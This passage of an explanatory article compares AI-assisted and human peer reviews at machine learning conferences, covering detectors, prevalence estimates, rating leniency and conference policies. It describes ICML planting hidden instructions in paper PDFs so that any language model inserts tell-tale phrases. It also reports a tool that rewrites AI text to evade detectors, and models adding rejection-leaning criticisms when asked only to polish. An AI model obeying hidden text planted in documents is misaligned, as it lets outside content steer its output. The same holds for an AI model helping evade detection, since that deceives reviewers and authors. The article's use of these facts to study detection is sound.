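# How AI-written and human-written peer reviews differ at machine learning conferences

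## How conference review works and what counts as an AI-written review

In peer review, experts judge research before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, the field behind current AI systems, conferences matter more than journals. The three most prestigious are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each now receives tens of thousands of papers a year and needs thousands of researchers to review them.

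Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many of those reviewers have written some or all of their reviews with a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as GPT, Claude or Gemini that reads and writes text. An "AI-written review" is any review whose text comes partly or wholly from an LLM. Researchers have compared these reviews with human ones on their scores, the reviewer's stated confidence, the flaws they raise, and how well their scores agree with the conference's decisions. The results affect how much an acceptance is worth. This includes acceptances in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as intended and how to check whether they do), because much of that research goes through the same conferences.

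### One paper's path through ICLR

Under ICLR's author guidelines, a research group that wants to present a paper at ICLR 2027 must submit an abstract by 11 September 2026 and the full paper by 16 September. The paper can have at most nine pages of main text and must not name its authors. Reviewers bid for papers based on the abstracts. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the paper from then on, checks the choice of reviewers. ICLR's guide for area chairs sets a target of three good reviews per paper. In the four previous years, papers received close to four reviews on average.

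Reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. On 29 October ICLR posts the reviews on OpenReview, a public website, and for two weeks the authors can reply and upload a revised paper. Reviewers may change their ratings in response. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5% among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision. From 12 November to 2 December the reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper in private. The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection and writes a metareview, which summarises the reviews and the discussion. Authors hear the result on 9 December.

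ICLR's program chairs wrote in 2025 that an area chair works from the reviews, the authors' reply, the discussion and their own assessment of the paper. No formula turns ratings into a decision, but decisions mostly follow the ratings. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) compared ratings and outcomes across several years of ICLR and found that most papers with an average rating below about 6.0 were rejected. The mix of outcomes changed little with reviewers' stated confidence.

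One reviewer's rating can decide whether a paper is accepted. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses a simple model that accepts the ICLR 2026 papers with the highest average ratings. In this model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating of a paper by one level would flip the decision for about 30% of submissions. So even a small tendency of AI-written reviews to rate higher or lower would change which papers are accepted.

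### The review form

A reviewer writes four passages: a summary of the paper, its strengths, its weaknesses, and questions for the authors. The reviewer also gives three sub-scores from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), which *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) defines. Soundness is whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the results are technically correct. Presentation is how clear the paper's explanations are. Contribution is whether the paper adds new and valuable knowledge, which it can do without beating the best existing method.

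The rating is the reviewer's overall recommendation. Its six levels kept their meaning when ICLR renumbered the scale in 2026:

| Meaning of the level | ICLR 2023–2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 1 | 0 |
| Reject, not good enough | 3 | 2 |
| Marginally below the acceptance threshold | 5 | 4 |
| Marginally above the acceptance threshold | 6 | 6 |
| Accept, good paper | 8 | 8 |
| Strong accept, should be highlighted at the conference | 10 | 10 |

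The last item is the reviewer's stated confidence in their own assessment, on a scale from 1 to 5. On the 2026 form, a 5 means the reviewer is certain, knows the related work very well and has carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A 4 means the reviewer is confident and thinks a misunderstanding is unlikely. A 3 means the reviewer is fairly confident but may have missed part of the paper or some earlier work. A 2 means the reviewer would defend their view but admits they may well have misunderstood something central. A 1 means the reviewer cannot assess the paper and has told the area chairs to find someone else.

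### Why raw scores do not compare across years

The renumbering makes it misleading to compare average ratings across years. According to Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*, the average rating fell from 5.12 in 2025 to 4.21 in 2026, but two changes in bookkeeping can account for the drop without reviewers having become harsher.

In November 2025, someone exploited a bug in OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats, bribes and collusion, ICLR restored all reviews and scores to their pre-discussion versions. The public ratings for ICLR 2026 therefore don't include the rise that usually happens during discussion. The average pre-discussion rating for 2025 was 4.78, according to Arbuzov and colleagues.

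The other is the rating scale, where every level from 5 down was numbered one point lower in 2026. About 68% of those first-round ratings in 2025 were a 5 or lower. If the 2025 reviewers had chosen the same levels on the 2026 form, their average would have been about 4.1, slightly below the 2026 figure.

For 2027, ICLR cut its scale to four levels, numbered 1 to 4. A 3 was a rejection in 2025, but in the 2027 conference that Arbuzov and colleagues simulated, the acceptance line fell at an average of 2.33 (two 2s and a 3, for example), so a paper with three 3s would be accepted comfortably. Other conferences use different scales. ICML's review form, for example, has a "weak accept" and a "weak reject" where ICLR had its two marginal levels.

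Numbers from the same year are comparable, although they may come from reviews of different papers. A within-paper comparison removes differences between papers by comparing an AI-written review with a human review of the same paper.

### Why most of the evidence comes from ICLR

ICLR leaves the reviews of every paper online, accepted or rejected. NeurIPS and ICML let authors decide whether to publish the reviews of a rejected paper, and few do. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) collected over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the three conferences for *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, and most of the NeurIPS and ICML papers had been accepted.

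That gap makes some questions impossible to answer. If AI-written reviews are too favorable to weak papers, most of the problem won't show up in a collection that leaves those papers out. It is also impossible to measure how well ratings separate accepted from rejected papers when nearly all the papers were accepted. The drawback of relying on ICLR is that most of the findings reflect one conference's form, rules and reviewers.

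Even ICLR's data needs careful interpretation, because many authors withdraw their papers after seeing the reviews. In its retrospective on that year's process, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 of them, and the conference accepted 5,355, which is 27.4% of all submissions but 39% of the papers that stayed until the decision. A study's results can depend on which of these two groups it uses. Sharma and colleagues had only the final ratings for 2024 and 2025, because OpenReview overwrites earlier ones. Reviewers' ratings of a paper tend to converge during discussion, so any difference between AI-assisted and human ratings may have been larger beforehand.

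### Eight times as many papers in four years

ICLR's reviewers rated 4,833 papers in 2023, 6,954 in 2024, 11,423 in 2025 and 18,791 in 2026. The number more than doubled to 40,458 for 2027, and by early November 2026 those papers had received 125,048 reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this first round of reviews took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review.

Many reviewers are required to review. Anyone with three or more papers at ICLR 2027 must review at least six, and those who don't finish on time risk having their own submissions rejected. Even so, there are too few expert reviewers. ICLR's program chairs reported that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. For 2027, they limited each author to 20 submissions, and to one submission on which no author has the publication record needed to review.

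This load probably contributes to reviewers' use of AI, and the program chairs describe reviewers who delegate their work to AI as a closely related problem. But the counts alone do not prove the link, because AI tools also became much better and easier to use over the same years, and a reviewer with only three papers to read might have used them anyway.

### Who sets the numbers

Studies apply the phrase "AI review" to three different things. What separates them, for anyone interested in scores, is who chose the numbers.

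An *AI-assisted review* is one that a human reviewer submitted and that a detector estimates to contain a substantial share of AI text. A detector is a program that estimates how much of a text came from a model. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold at 15%, which about 27% of reviews exceeded at the latest ICLR they studied. The term covers very different behaviour. One reviewer might read the paper closely and have a model tidy the English, while another might paste in a list of weaknesses that the model came up with. In both cases a person enters the rating and the stated confidence.

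A *fully generated review* is also a real submission, but a detector attributes the whole text to a model. For ICLR 2026, the organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. A human still entered the scores, but nobody else can tell whether that person decided on them or copied them from a chatbot's answer.

Researchers create a *study-generated review* by giving a model a paper and instructions. The model produces everything, including the rating, and the review never reaches a conference. For instance, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review the same 300 ICLR 2026 papers, using the rating and confidence levels from that year's form. Of the three designs, this is the only one in which the scores are certainly the model's own. But each score comes from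 one model under one set of instructions, so a result for GPT-4o, released in 2024, may not hold for the models of late 2026.

The terms used in the literature do not always match these categories. The reviews that Sharma and colleagues call "fully LLM-generated" are study-generated, because the researchers prompted a model to write them. Since July 2026, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has been testing a newer arrangement that fits none of the three categories, in which every submission receives an AI review restricted to soundness alongside the usual human reviews.

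Readers can't reliably tell from a conference's rules how a given review was written. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide let reviewers use language models as a writing aid but required them to disclose it. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who use a model to submit the assessment they wrote without it. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 split reviewers into two groups. It barred one from using models at all and let the other use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to ask for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to write the review.

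In an anonymous survey of 1,486 ICML reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Treating every review submitted under the ban as human-written would therefore misclassify many of them.

### Four properties that can come apart

*Severity* is how harsh a review is, both in its rating and in how serious the reviewer says the flaws are. *Leniency* means giving higher ratings than human reviewers give to the same papers. *Rating compression* means using so narrow a part of the scale that good and bad papers get nearly the same rating.

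*Stated confidence* is the 1-to-5 figure on the review form that records how sure reviewers say they are. Calibration is how closely that figure matches how often their judgements turn out to be right.

*Focus* is which flaws a reviewer chooses to raise. Some criticisms depend on having understood the paper, such as an error in the third step of a proof. Others point to checklist-style flaws, which could be raised about almost any paper. Examples include a missing baseline (an existing method to compare against), a missing ablation (a test that removes one component to see whether it matters), or the lack of one more dataset. These criticisms can be fair, but a reviewer can make them without having followed the argument.

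*Outcome agreement* is how well a review's rating matches the final decision. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Area chairs make mistakes and human reviewers often disagree, so a rating can match the decision and still be wrong about the paper.

The number of weaknesses a review lists can be a poor guide to its rating, as an invented example shows. A paper proposes a way to shrink image-recognition models without losing accuracy. Reviewer A lists nine weaknesses, including two missing baselines, no ablation, too few datasets and no discussion of limitations, but rates the paper 8 on the 2026 scale, with a stated confidence of 4. Reviewer B lists only one weakness: some of the test images were also in the training data, which makes the accuracy figures invalid. B rates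 the paper 2, with a confidence of 3. The area chair checks B's point, finds it correct and rejects the paper.

Reviewer A lists more flaws than the other reviewer but gives a rating six points higher. A is also more confident, focuses on checklist-style points, and gives a rating that disagrees with the final decision. If a model generated the whole review for a study, the model was too generous, but if A only used AI to help with the review, A may have chosen the 8.

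## How AI-written reviews are detected and how common they are

Comparing submitted reviews requires sorting them into AI-written and human-written ones, usually from the text alone. ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use in 2026, but someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer has little reason to admit it. Most published figures therefore come from software that infers authorship from wording. Its mistakes distort the counts and obscure differences between the two groups' ratings, confidence or criticisms.

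### Counting words across a whole conference

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used shifts in word frequency to estimate how much review text came from a language model. In ICLR 2024 reviews, a sentence was 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" as in earlier reviews, and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

The researchers compared two reference collections. One contained human-written ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT. For the other, they had a model write reviews from the papers and the conference's review questions. They then calculated the share of sentences in each collection that contained each adjective. They used adjectives because other parts of speech gave less stable results, and they excluded technical terms.

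These shares define two probability distributions, P for human sentences and Q for AI sentences. For a sentence x, P(x) is the product of the human share for each adjective in x and one minus the human share for each adjective not in x. Q(x) is the same product with the AI shares.

Liang and colleagues then treat a conference's reviews as a mixture, in which an unknown share α of the sentences comes from Q and the rest from P. A sentence then has probability (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the α that maximises

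L(α) = Σ log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)),

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

An invented example with a single marker word shows how this works. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences and 21% of AI sentences, and that 30 of a conference's 1,000 review sentences contain it. A sentence with the word has probability 0.01(1 − α) + 0.21α, or 0.01 + 0.20α. A sentence without it has probability 0.99 − 0.20α. So

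L(α) = 30 log(0.01 + 0.20α) + 970 log(0.99 − 0.20α).

With natural logarithms, L is −147.9 at α = 0, −134.7 at α = 0.1 and −139.6 at α = 0.2. It peaks at α = 0.1, where the share of sentences predicted to contain "meticulous" matches the observed 3%. An estimated 100 of the 1,000 sentences are therefore AI text, although nobody can tell which ones. Of the 30 sentences with "meticulous", about 21 would come from a model and 9 from people.

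A second marker word adds evidence. If "commendable" has the same two frequencies and occurs independently of the first word, a sentence with both words is 441 times as probable under Q as under P. A sentence with only one of them is about 17 times as probable, and one with neither is about 0.64 times as probable. The real method uses a long list of adjectives, so most sentences contribute a little evidence.

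Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points for ICLR and NeurIPS and within 2.4 for CoRL, a robotics conference. On real reviews from just before ChatGPT, the method still estimated an AI share of 1.6% to 2.4%, so very low estimates are weak evidence of AI use. Having ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in human reviews barely changed the estimate, but when a model expanded a bare outline into a full review, the method counted the result almost entirely as AI-written. A high α is therefore possible even if reviewers supplied every criticism themselves.

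At the first conferences after ChatGPT's release, the estimated AI share of review text ranged from 6.5% at CoRL 2023 to 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Reviews at Nature family journals showed no significant rise. The AI share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and among reviewers who later replied less to authors. Time pressure could explain both patterns, but the data can't show whether it did.

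### From a conference to a single review

The method works on a whole conference because chance variations in wording average out. Sharma and colleagues needed to label individual reviews, so they estimated α separately for each one and applied their 15% threshold (α = 0.15).

A single review contains much less evidence. In the example with one marker word, a 20-sentence review that uses "meticulous" once has the word in 5% of its sentences, which gives an α of 0.2, above the threshold. But about 18% of entirely human-written reviews of that length would contain the word at least once by chance. A longer word list makes such errors much rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

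Sharma and colleagues took their word frequencies from abstracts of computer science papers and from AI paraphrases of those abstracts, not from reviews. They acknowledge that the method may miss reviews written with Claude or Gemini, because the paraphrases came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

By this measure, the AI-assisted share of ICLR reviews rose from 15.5% in 2024 to 26.65% in 2025. Area chairs used AI even more, with up to 49% of the 2025 metareviews over the threshold. At NeurIPS, however, Sharma and colleagues' counts work out to 21% of reviews in 2024 and 17% in 2025, nearly all of them for accepted papers. Reviewers there may have used AI less, or they may have moved to newer models whose vocabulary is less like that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in which case the method would show a fall even if AI use had not fallen.

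### Classifiers that label single reviews

Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI detection, built EditLens, a neural network that classifies texts one at a time. The company trained it on human texts paired with AI-edited versions to estimate how far the editing has moved a text from its original. For a new review, EditLens has no original to compare, so it estimates that distance from the wording alone. It then assigns the review to one of five categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, medium AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. The three middle categories also cover text that a person wrote with AI assistance.

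In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reported that EditLens labelled 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

Pangram sells AI detection, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers, and Emi ends the post by urging conferences and publishers to adopt such tools. But as a useful control, Emi also ran EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 of them lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 medium edited, 1 in 10,000 heavily edited, and none fully generated. If that holds for 2026, almost none of the 15,899 reviews were written without any AI.

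In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked EditLens's labels against authors' complaints. They searched 159,775 comments by ICLR 2026 authors and found 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. EditLens had labelled 50 of them (86.2%) fully AI-generated and only two fully human. Authors often supported their accusations against those 50 with evidence such as invented citations, and the reviewer who submitted one of them admitted using ChatGPT. The accusations against the other eight were vague.

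The percentage makes this support look stronger than it is. Authors complain about the most blatant cases, which are also the easiest for a detector to catch. The complaints don't account for human reviews that EditLens may have mislabelled without anyone objecting. Pangram had also published its label for every review online, so some authors may have checked the labels on their papers' reviews before complaining.

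### Where the classifiers go wrong

Neither check covers reviews that a person and a model wrote together. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested such reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2013 to 2017 and had models write or rewrite reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human input. The table shows the share that two commercial detectors labelled "AI" rather than "Mixed" or "Human". All rows except the first are from the harder part of the test, which used varied prompts and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

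| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished the language | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| A model wrote it with extra advice on good reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |

Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably overstates how many ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. But errors on human drafts that were carefully polished with AI can't explain most of that figure. By the paper's figures, Pangram mislabels 3.1% of such reviews, so even if all 75,800 reviews had been of this kind, it would have mislabelled about 2,350, or 15% of the 15,899 it labelled fully AI-generated.

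When the polishing prompt included the paper, or didn't tell the model to preserve the draft's content, models often added criticisms of their own, and Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". In one example, the reviewer's draft praised some of the results and asked how the authors had trained one component. The polished version recommended rejecting the paper and requested more ablation studies.

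The third row is the most uncertain. A reviewer who reads the paper, notes four serious problems and has a model write them up will almost always get the same label as one who never opened the paper. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many reviews a model worded, but the label doesn't show how many reviewers also left the judgement to the model.

Pangram's count can also be too low. Saha and colleagues ran fully AI-generated reviews through a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to make it look human. Pangram labelled all of the reviews "AI" before the rewriting, but afterwards it labelled 44.6% "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed".

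### Putting the figures side by side

| Conference | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL 2023 | Review sentences | 6.5% | Liang and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Review sentences | 9.1% | Liang and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2023 | Review sentences | 16.9% | Liang and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | Review sentences | 10.6% | Liang and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | Reviews with α above 0.15 | 15.5% | Sharma and colleagues |
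| ICLR 2025 | Reviews with α above 0.15 | 26.65% | Sharma and colleagues |
| ICLR 2025 | Metareviews with α above 0.15 | up to 49% | Sharma and colleagues |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews labelled fully AI-generated | 21% | Emi |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews with any AI involvement | over 50% | Emi |

The two ICLR 2024 figures differ because one counts sentences and the other counts reviews. The 26.65% for 2025 and the 21% for 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 figure includes reviews that are only partly AI text and the 2026 figure doesn't. Emi's "over 50%" is a closer match to the 2025 figure, but it includes light editing, which the word-frequency method mostly doesn't count. AI use clearly grew over these years, but the change of method makes it impossible to say by how much.

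The newest of these reviews date from autumn 2025. Models have changed since then, and so have ICLR's rules.

### How mislabelling shrinks a measured difference

Suppose a conference has 1,000 reviews. The 700 that people wrote alone have an average rating of 5.0, and the 300 written with AI help have an average of 5.5, so the true difference is 0.5 points. A detector correctly flags 240 of the 300 AI-assisted reviews and wrongly flags 60 of the 700 human ones.

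In this example, the flagged group contains 240 AI-assisted reviews and 60 human ones, with an average rating of 5.4. The unflagged group contains 640 human reviews and 60 AI-assisted ones, with an average of 5.04. A researcher who trusts the labels would report a difference of 0.36 points, almost 30% smaller than the true difference of about 0.5.

Let *a* be the share of flagged reviews that are AI-assisted, and *b* the share of unflagged reviews that are. The measured difference between flagged and unflagged reviews is (*a* − *b*) times the true difference between AI-assisted and other reviews. Here *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.086, so the measured difference is 71% of the true one. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't correct this, because the labels are just as unreliable within a paper.

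Baumann and colleagues compare the reviews that Pangram labelled fully generated with all the others, but more than a third of those others had some AI involvement by Pangram's count. They note that the true differences between AI-written and human-written reviews may therefore be larger than the ones they measured.

This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the ratings, which may not hold for a method based on adjectives. "Commendable" and "meticulous" are words of praise, so a human reviewer who likes a paper is more likely to use them. If the method flags enthusiastic human reviews more often than critical ones, it will make AI-assisted reviews look more generous than they are. A small measured difference could therefore understate or overstate the true one, and the detector's overall error rate is not enough to tell which.

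### What the conferences allowed and what they did about violations

The August 2025 policy behind ICLR's 2026 rules did not outright ban reviewers from using a model to write a whole review. It warned that reviewers would be responsible for any false statements, and that giving a model an unpublished paper could breach confidentiality, which could lead to the rejection of all the reviewer's own submissions. Saha and colleagues later classed the policy as allowing AI only for polishing reviews, while Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that permitted AI for writing them.

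On 19 November 2025, a day after Emi's post, ICLR announced that it would use detectors to find suspect reviews and leave the judgement to area chairs. Reviewers whose reviews contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. In its March 2026 retrospective, ICLR described a milder procedure for reviews. If both of the conference's detectors flagged a review, area chairs could count that as one sign of low quality. ICLR will drop reviewers whose work area chairs repeatedly flagged as poor. The program chairs said they did not want to penalise reviewers for using a model to help write up sound judgements. They did not say how many reviews both detectors flagged, so there is no official number to compare with Pangram's.

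ICML 2026 divided its reviewers between two policies. Policy A banned them from using language models, while Policy B allowed limited use but did not let them ask a model to summarize the paper. Authors could require reviewers under Policy A or accept reviewers under either policy. Every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were fine.

ICML enforced Policy A by hiding instructions in the papers' PDFs rather than using a text classifier, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contains both is very strong evidence that the reviewer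 used a language model. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had simply noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. ICML put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who review in return for having their own paper considered. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without further review, even though some co-authors had broken no rule.

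The real number of violations was certainly higher. Models did not always follow the hidden instruction, though most did so more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests. The trap was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and it only works on reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste in the answer with little editing. In ICML's later survey, more than a fifth of the respondents under Policy A admitted using a model. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, helped develop the trap and co-wrote the critique of detectors by Saha and colleagues, so he is not neutral between the two approaches. But their error rates do differ as he argues. The trap produces almost no false accusations but misses many guilty reviewers. Pangram catches nearly all fully generated reviews but wrongly flags some polished ones.

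In 2026, NeurIPS used Pangram on submissions to its position paper track. Pangram splits a long text into windows and labels each one, and it flagged every window in 273 of the 969 submissions. According to Saha and colleagues, NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions for substantial AI use. They consider these rejections easier to defend than punishing reviewers on the same evidence. A paper fills many windows, so a few wrong labels need not decide the outcome, whereas a typical review in their test had about 350 words and fit in a single window. However, one author's style could cause the same error in many of a paper's windows.

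## Scores in reviews that people wrote with AI help

Reviewers who write with AI help still enter the rating themselves. In three analyses covering ICLR 2024 to 2026, AI-assisted reviews had slightly higher ratings than human ones. A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 found practically no difference in ratings between reviewers who were allowed some AI help and those who were not. But many reviewers in that experiment ignored their instructions, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

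### Two reviews of the same paper

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers at ICLR 2024. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero put the probability that a person had written it alone below 50%. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, close to the 15.5% that Sharma and colleagues later estimated from word frequencies. Almost half of the papers had at least one such review.

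Russo Latona and colleagues compared ratings on the 3,357 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones. On average, the AI-assisted rating was 0.14 points higher than a human rating of the same paper, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.19. They also set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of the paper's quality. When that review gave the lowest rating, a 1, the AI-assisted ratings were on average 0.45 points higher than the remaining human ones, with a wide interval of 0.13 to 0.78.

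An average gap depends partly on how ICLR numbers its levels. Moving from a 5 to a 6 adds one point and moving from a 6 to an 8 adds two, although both are a single step on the form. Russo Latona and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that uses only the order of the ratings:

log[Pr(r ≤ a) / Pr(r > a)] = αₐ − γL

Here r is the rating, a is any level below the top one, and L is 1 for an AI-assisted review and 0 for a human one. Each level has its own constant αₐ, but γ is the same for all levels. A positive γ means that AI help is associated with higher odds of a rating above any given level.

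From this model, they estimated that when an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper give different ratings, the AI-assisted rating is higher 53.4% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

### From ratings to acceptance

Russo Latona and colleagues then asked whether the higher ratings changed decisions. For each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review, they looked for a paper with the same number of reviews, all human-written, and the same ratings except for one. For example, a paper with human ratings of 5, 5 and 6 and one AI-assisted review could be matched with a paper whose four human ratings included 5, 5 and 6. If several papers qualified, they chose the one with the most similar abstract and reviews. They found a match for 2,580 of the 2,619 papers.

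The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those with only human reviews (p = 0.024). The effect was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose shared ratings averaged at least 5 but less than 6. ICLR accepted 73.6% of the borderline papers that had only human reviews.

A rough calculation suggests that the rating gap would change the odds of acceptance by about as much as the average effect. If a paper has four reviews and one rating rises by 0.14, its average rating rises by 0.035. In a model that Sharma and colleagues fitted to ICLR decisions from 2024 and 2025, one extra point of average rating multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 28. An extra 0.035 points would multiply them by about 1.12, compared with Russo Latona and colleagues' average estimate of 1.14.

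Their estimate for borderline papers is 1.31, which is more than the rating gap explains, but this figure is less reliable. They analysed seven groups separately, which makes it more likely that one would show a large result by chance, and the margin of error for borderline papers easily includes 1.12.

### A regression on two years of reviews

Sharma and colleagues studied the same ICLR 2024 papers, added those from ICLR 2025, and used word frequency instead of GPTZero to identify AI-assisted reviews. For papers with little AI-written text, the average rating was 5.12 in human reviews and 5.37 in AI-assisted reviews. The AI-assisted ratings were also less spread out, with more in the middle of the scale and fewer low ones.

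Such a gap could arise without AI having any effect. Perhaps reviewers in some research areas both use AI more and rate more generously. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂T + β₃XT + γ′Z + ε

Y is the rating, T is 1 if the review is AI-assisted, and X is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted. Z is the paper's research area, out of 23, and ε is everything the model leaves out. For human papers, X is 0, so β₂ is the difference in rating between AI-assisted and human reviews, estimated at 0.253 points (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.283). For AI-assisted papers the difference was 0.63 points, but most of the excess disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper.

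Reading β₂ as the effect of AI help requires an assumption called conditional ignorability. Imagine that every review has two possible ratings: Y(1), the one the paper gets if its reviewer uses AI, and Y(0), the one it gets if the reviewer doesn't. Only one of them ever exists. The assumption is

T ⟂ {Y(0), Y(1)} | X, Z,

which means that among papers in the same area and with the same AI status, the use of AI in a review is unrelated to both possible ratings. It fails if reviewers turn to AI more often for better papers, or if generous reviewers use AI more than strict ones do.

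To control for differences between papers, Sharma and colleagues looked only at the 10,945 papers that had both human and AI-assisted reviews. For each paper, they subtracted the average human rating from the average AI-assisted rating. The mean difference for human-written papers was 0.244 points, almost exactly the regression's figure, so differences in paper quality explain very little of the gap.

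Sharma and colleagues describe this comparison as observing both possible outcomes for the same paper, which goes too far because the two ratings come from different people. Suppose AI never changed anyone's rating, but the reviewers who used it happened to be a quarter of a point more generous than other reviewers. The regression and the within-paper comparison would both show a gap of about 0.25.

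### The gap is largest for weak papers

Sharma and colleagues also set aside one randomly chosen human review per paper and used its rating to sort the papers by quality, to see which ones benefited. For papers where that rating was 3 or lower, scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in the remaining human reviews. The gap narrowed as that rating rose and was close to zero for strong papers.

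One reviewer's rating is a poor measure of a paper's quality. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between two reviewers' ratings of the same ICLR 2026 paper, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They used ratings from before the discussion, and the final ratings that Sharma and colleagues used probably agree better. Still, Sharma and colleagues' weak group must include many decent papers that had one harsh reviewer. These papers blur the contrast between the weak and strong groups, so the gap for papers that really are weak may exceed half a point.

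The low correlation also means that, for a single paper, which reviewers it gets matters far more than whether one of them used AI. But a consistent bias towards weak papers remains over thousands of papers, after lucky and unlucky reviewer assignments cancel out.

### Why accepted papers hide the difference

When Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression on accepted ICLR papers only, the gap disappeared. AI-assisted ratings of human papers were now 0.05 points lower than human ones. The averages at the other conferences, where nearly all the public reviews belong to accepted papers, were similar:

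| Reviews of human papers | Human | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 and 2025, all papers | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| ICLR 2024 and 2025, accepted papers | 6.47 | 6.41 |
| NeurIPS 2024, mostly accepted papers | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| NeurIPS 2025, mostly accepted papers (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.31 | 4.29 |
| ICML 2025, mostly accepted papers (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.28 |

A hypothetical conference shows why. It receives 100 papers and accepts the best 30. AI help adds 0.36 points to the ratings of the 70 rejected papers and nothing to the ratings of the accepted ones. A researcher who can see every review finds an average gap of 0.25 points. A researcher who can see only the reviews of accepted papers finds no gap and might conclude that AI help has no effect on ratings.

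ICLR's real figures fit this pattern. ICLR accepted about 31% of the papers in Sharma and colleagues' data, so if the gap was 0.25 for all papers and −0.05 for accepted ones, it was about 0.4 for the rest. The NeurIPS and ICML averages are therefore weak evidence against leniency.

An extra half point on one review rarely gets a paper accepted when the other reviewers want to reject it. It mainly changes decisions for papers near the acceptance line, where the score gap between AI-assisted and other reviews is smaller, so its overall effect on decisions is limited.

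### ICLR 2026, and reports that AI reviews are harsher

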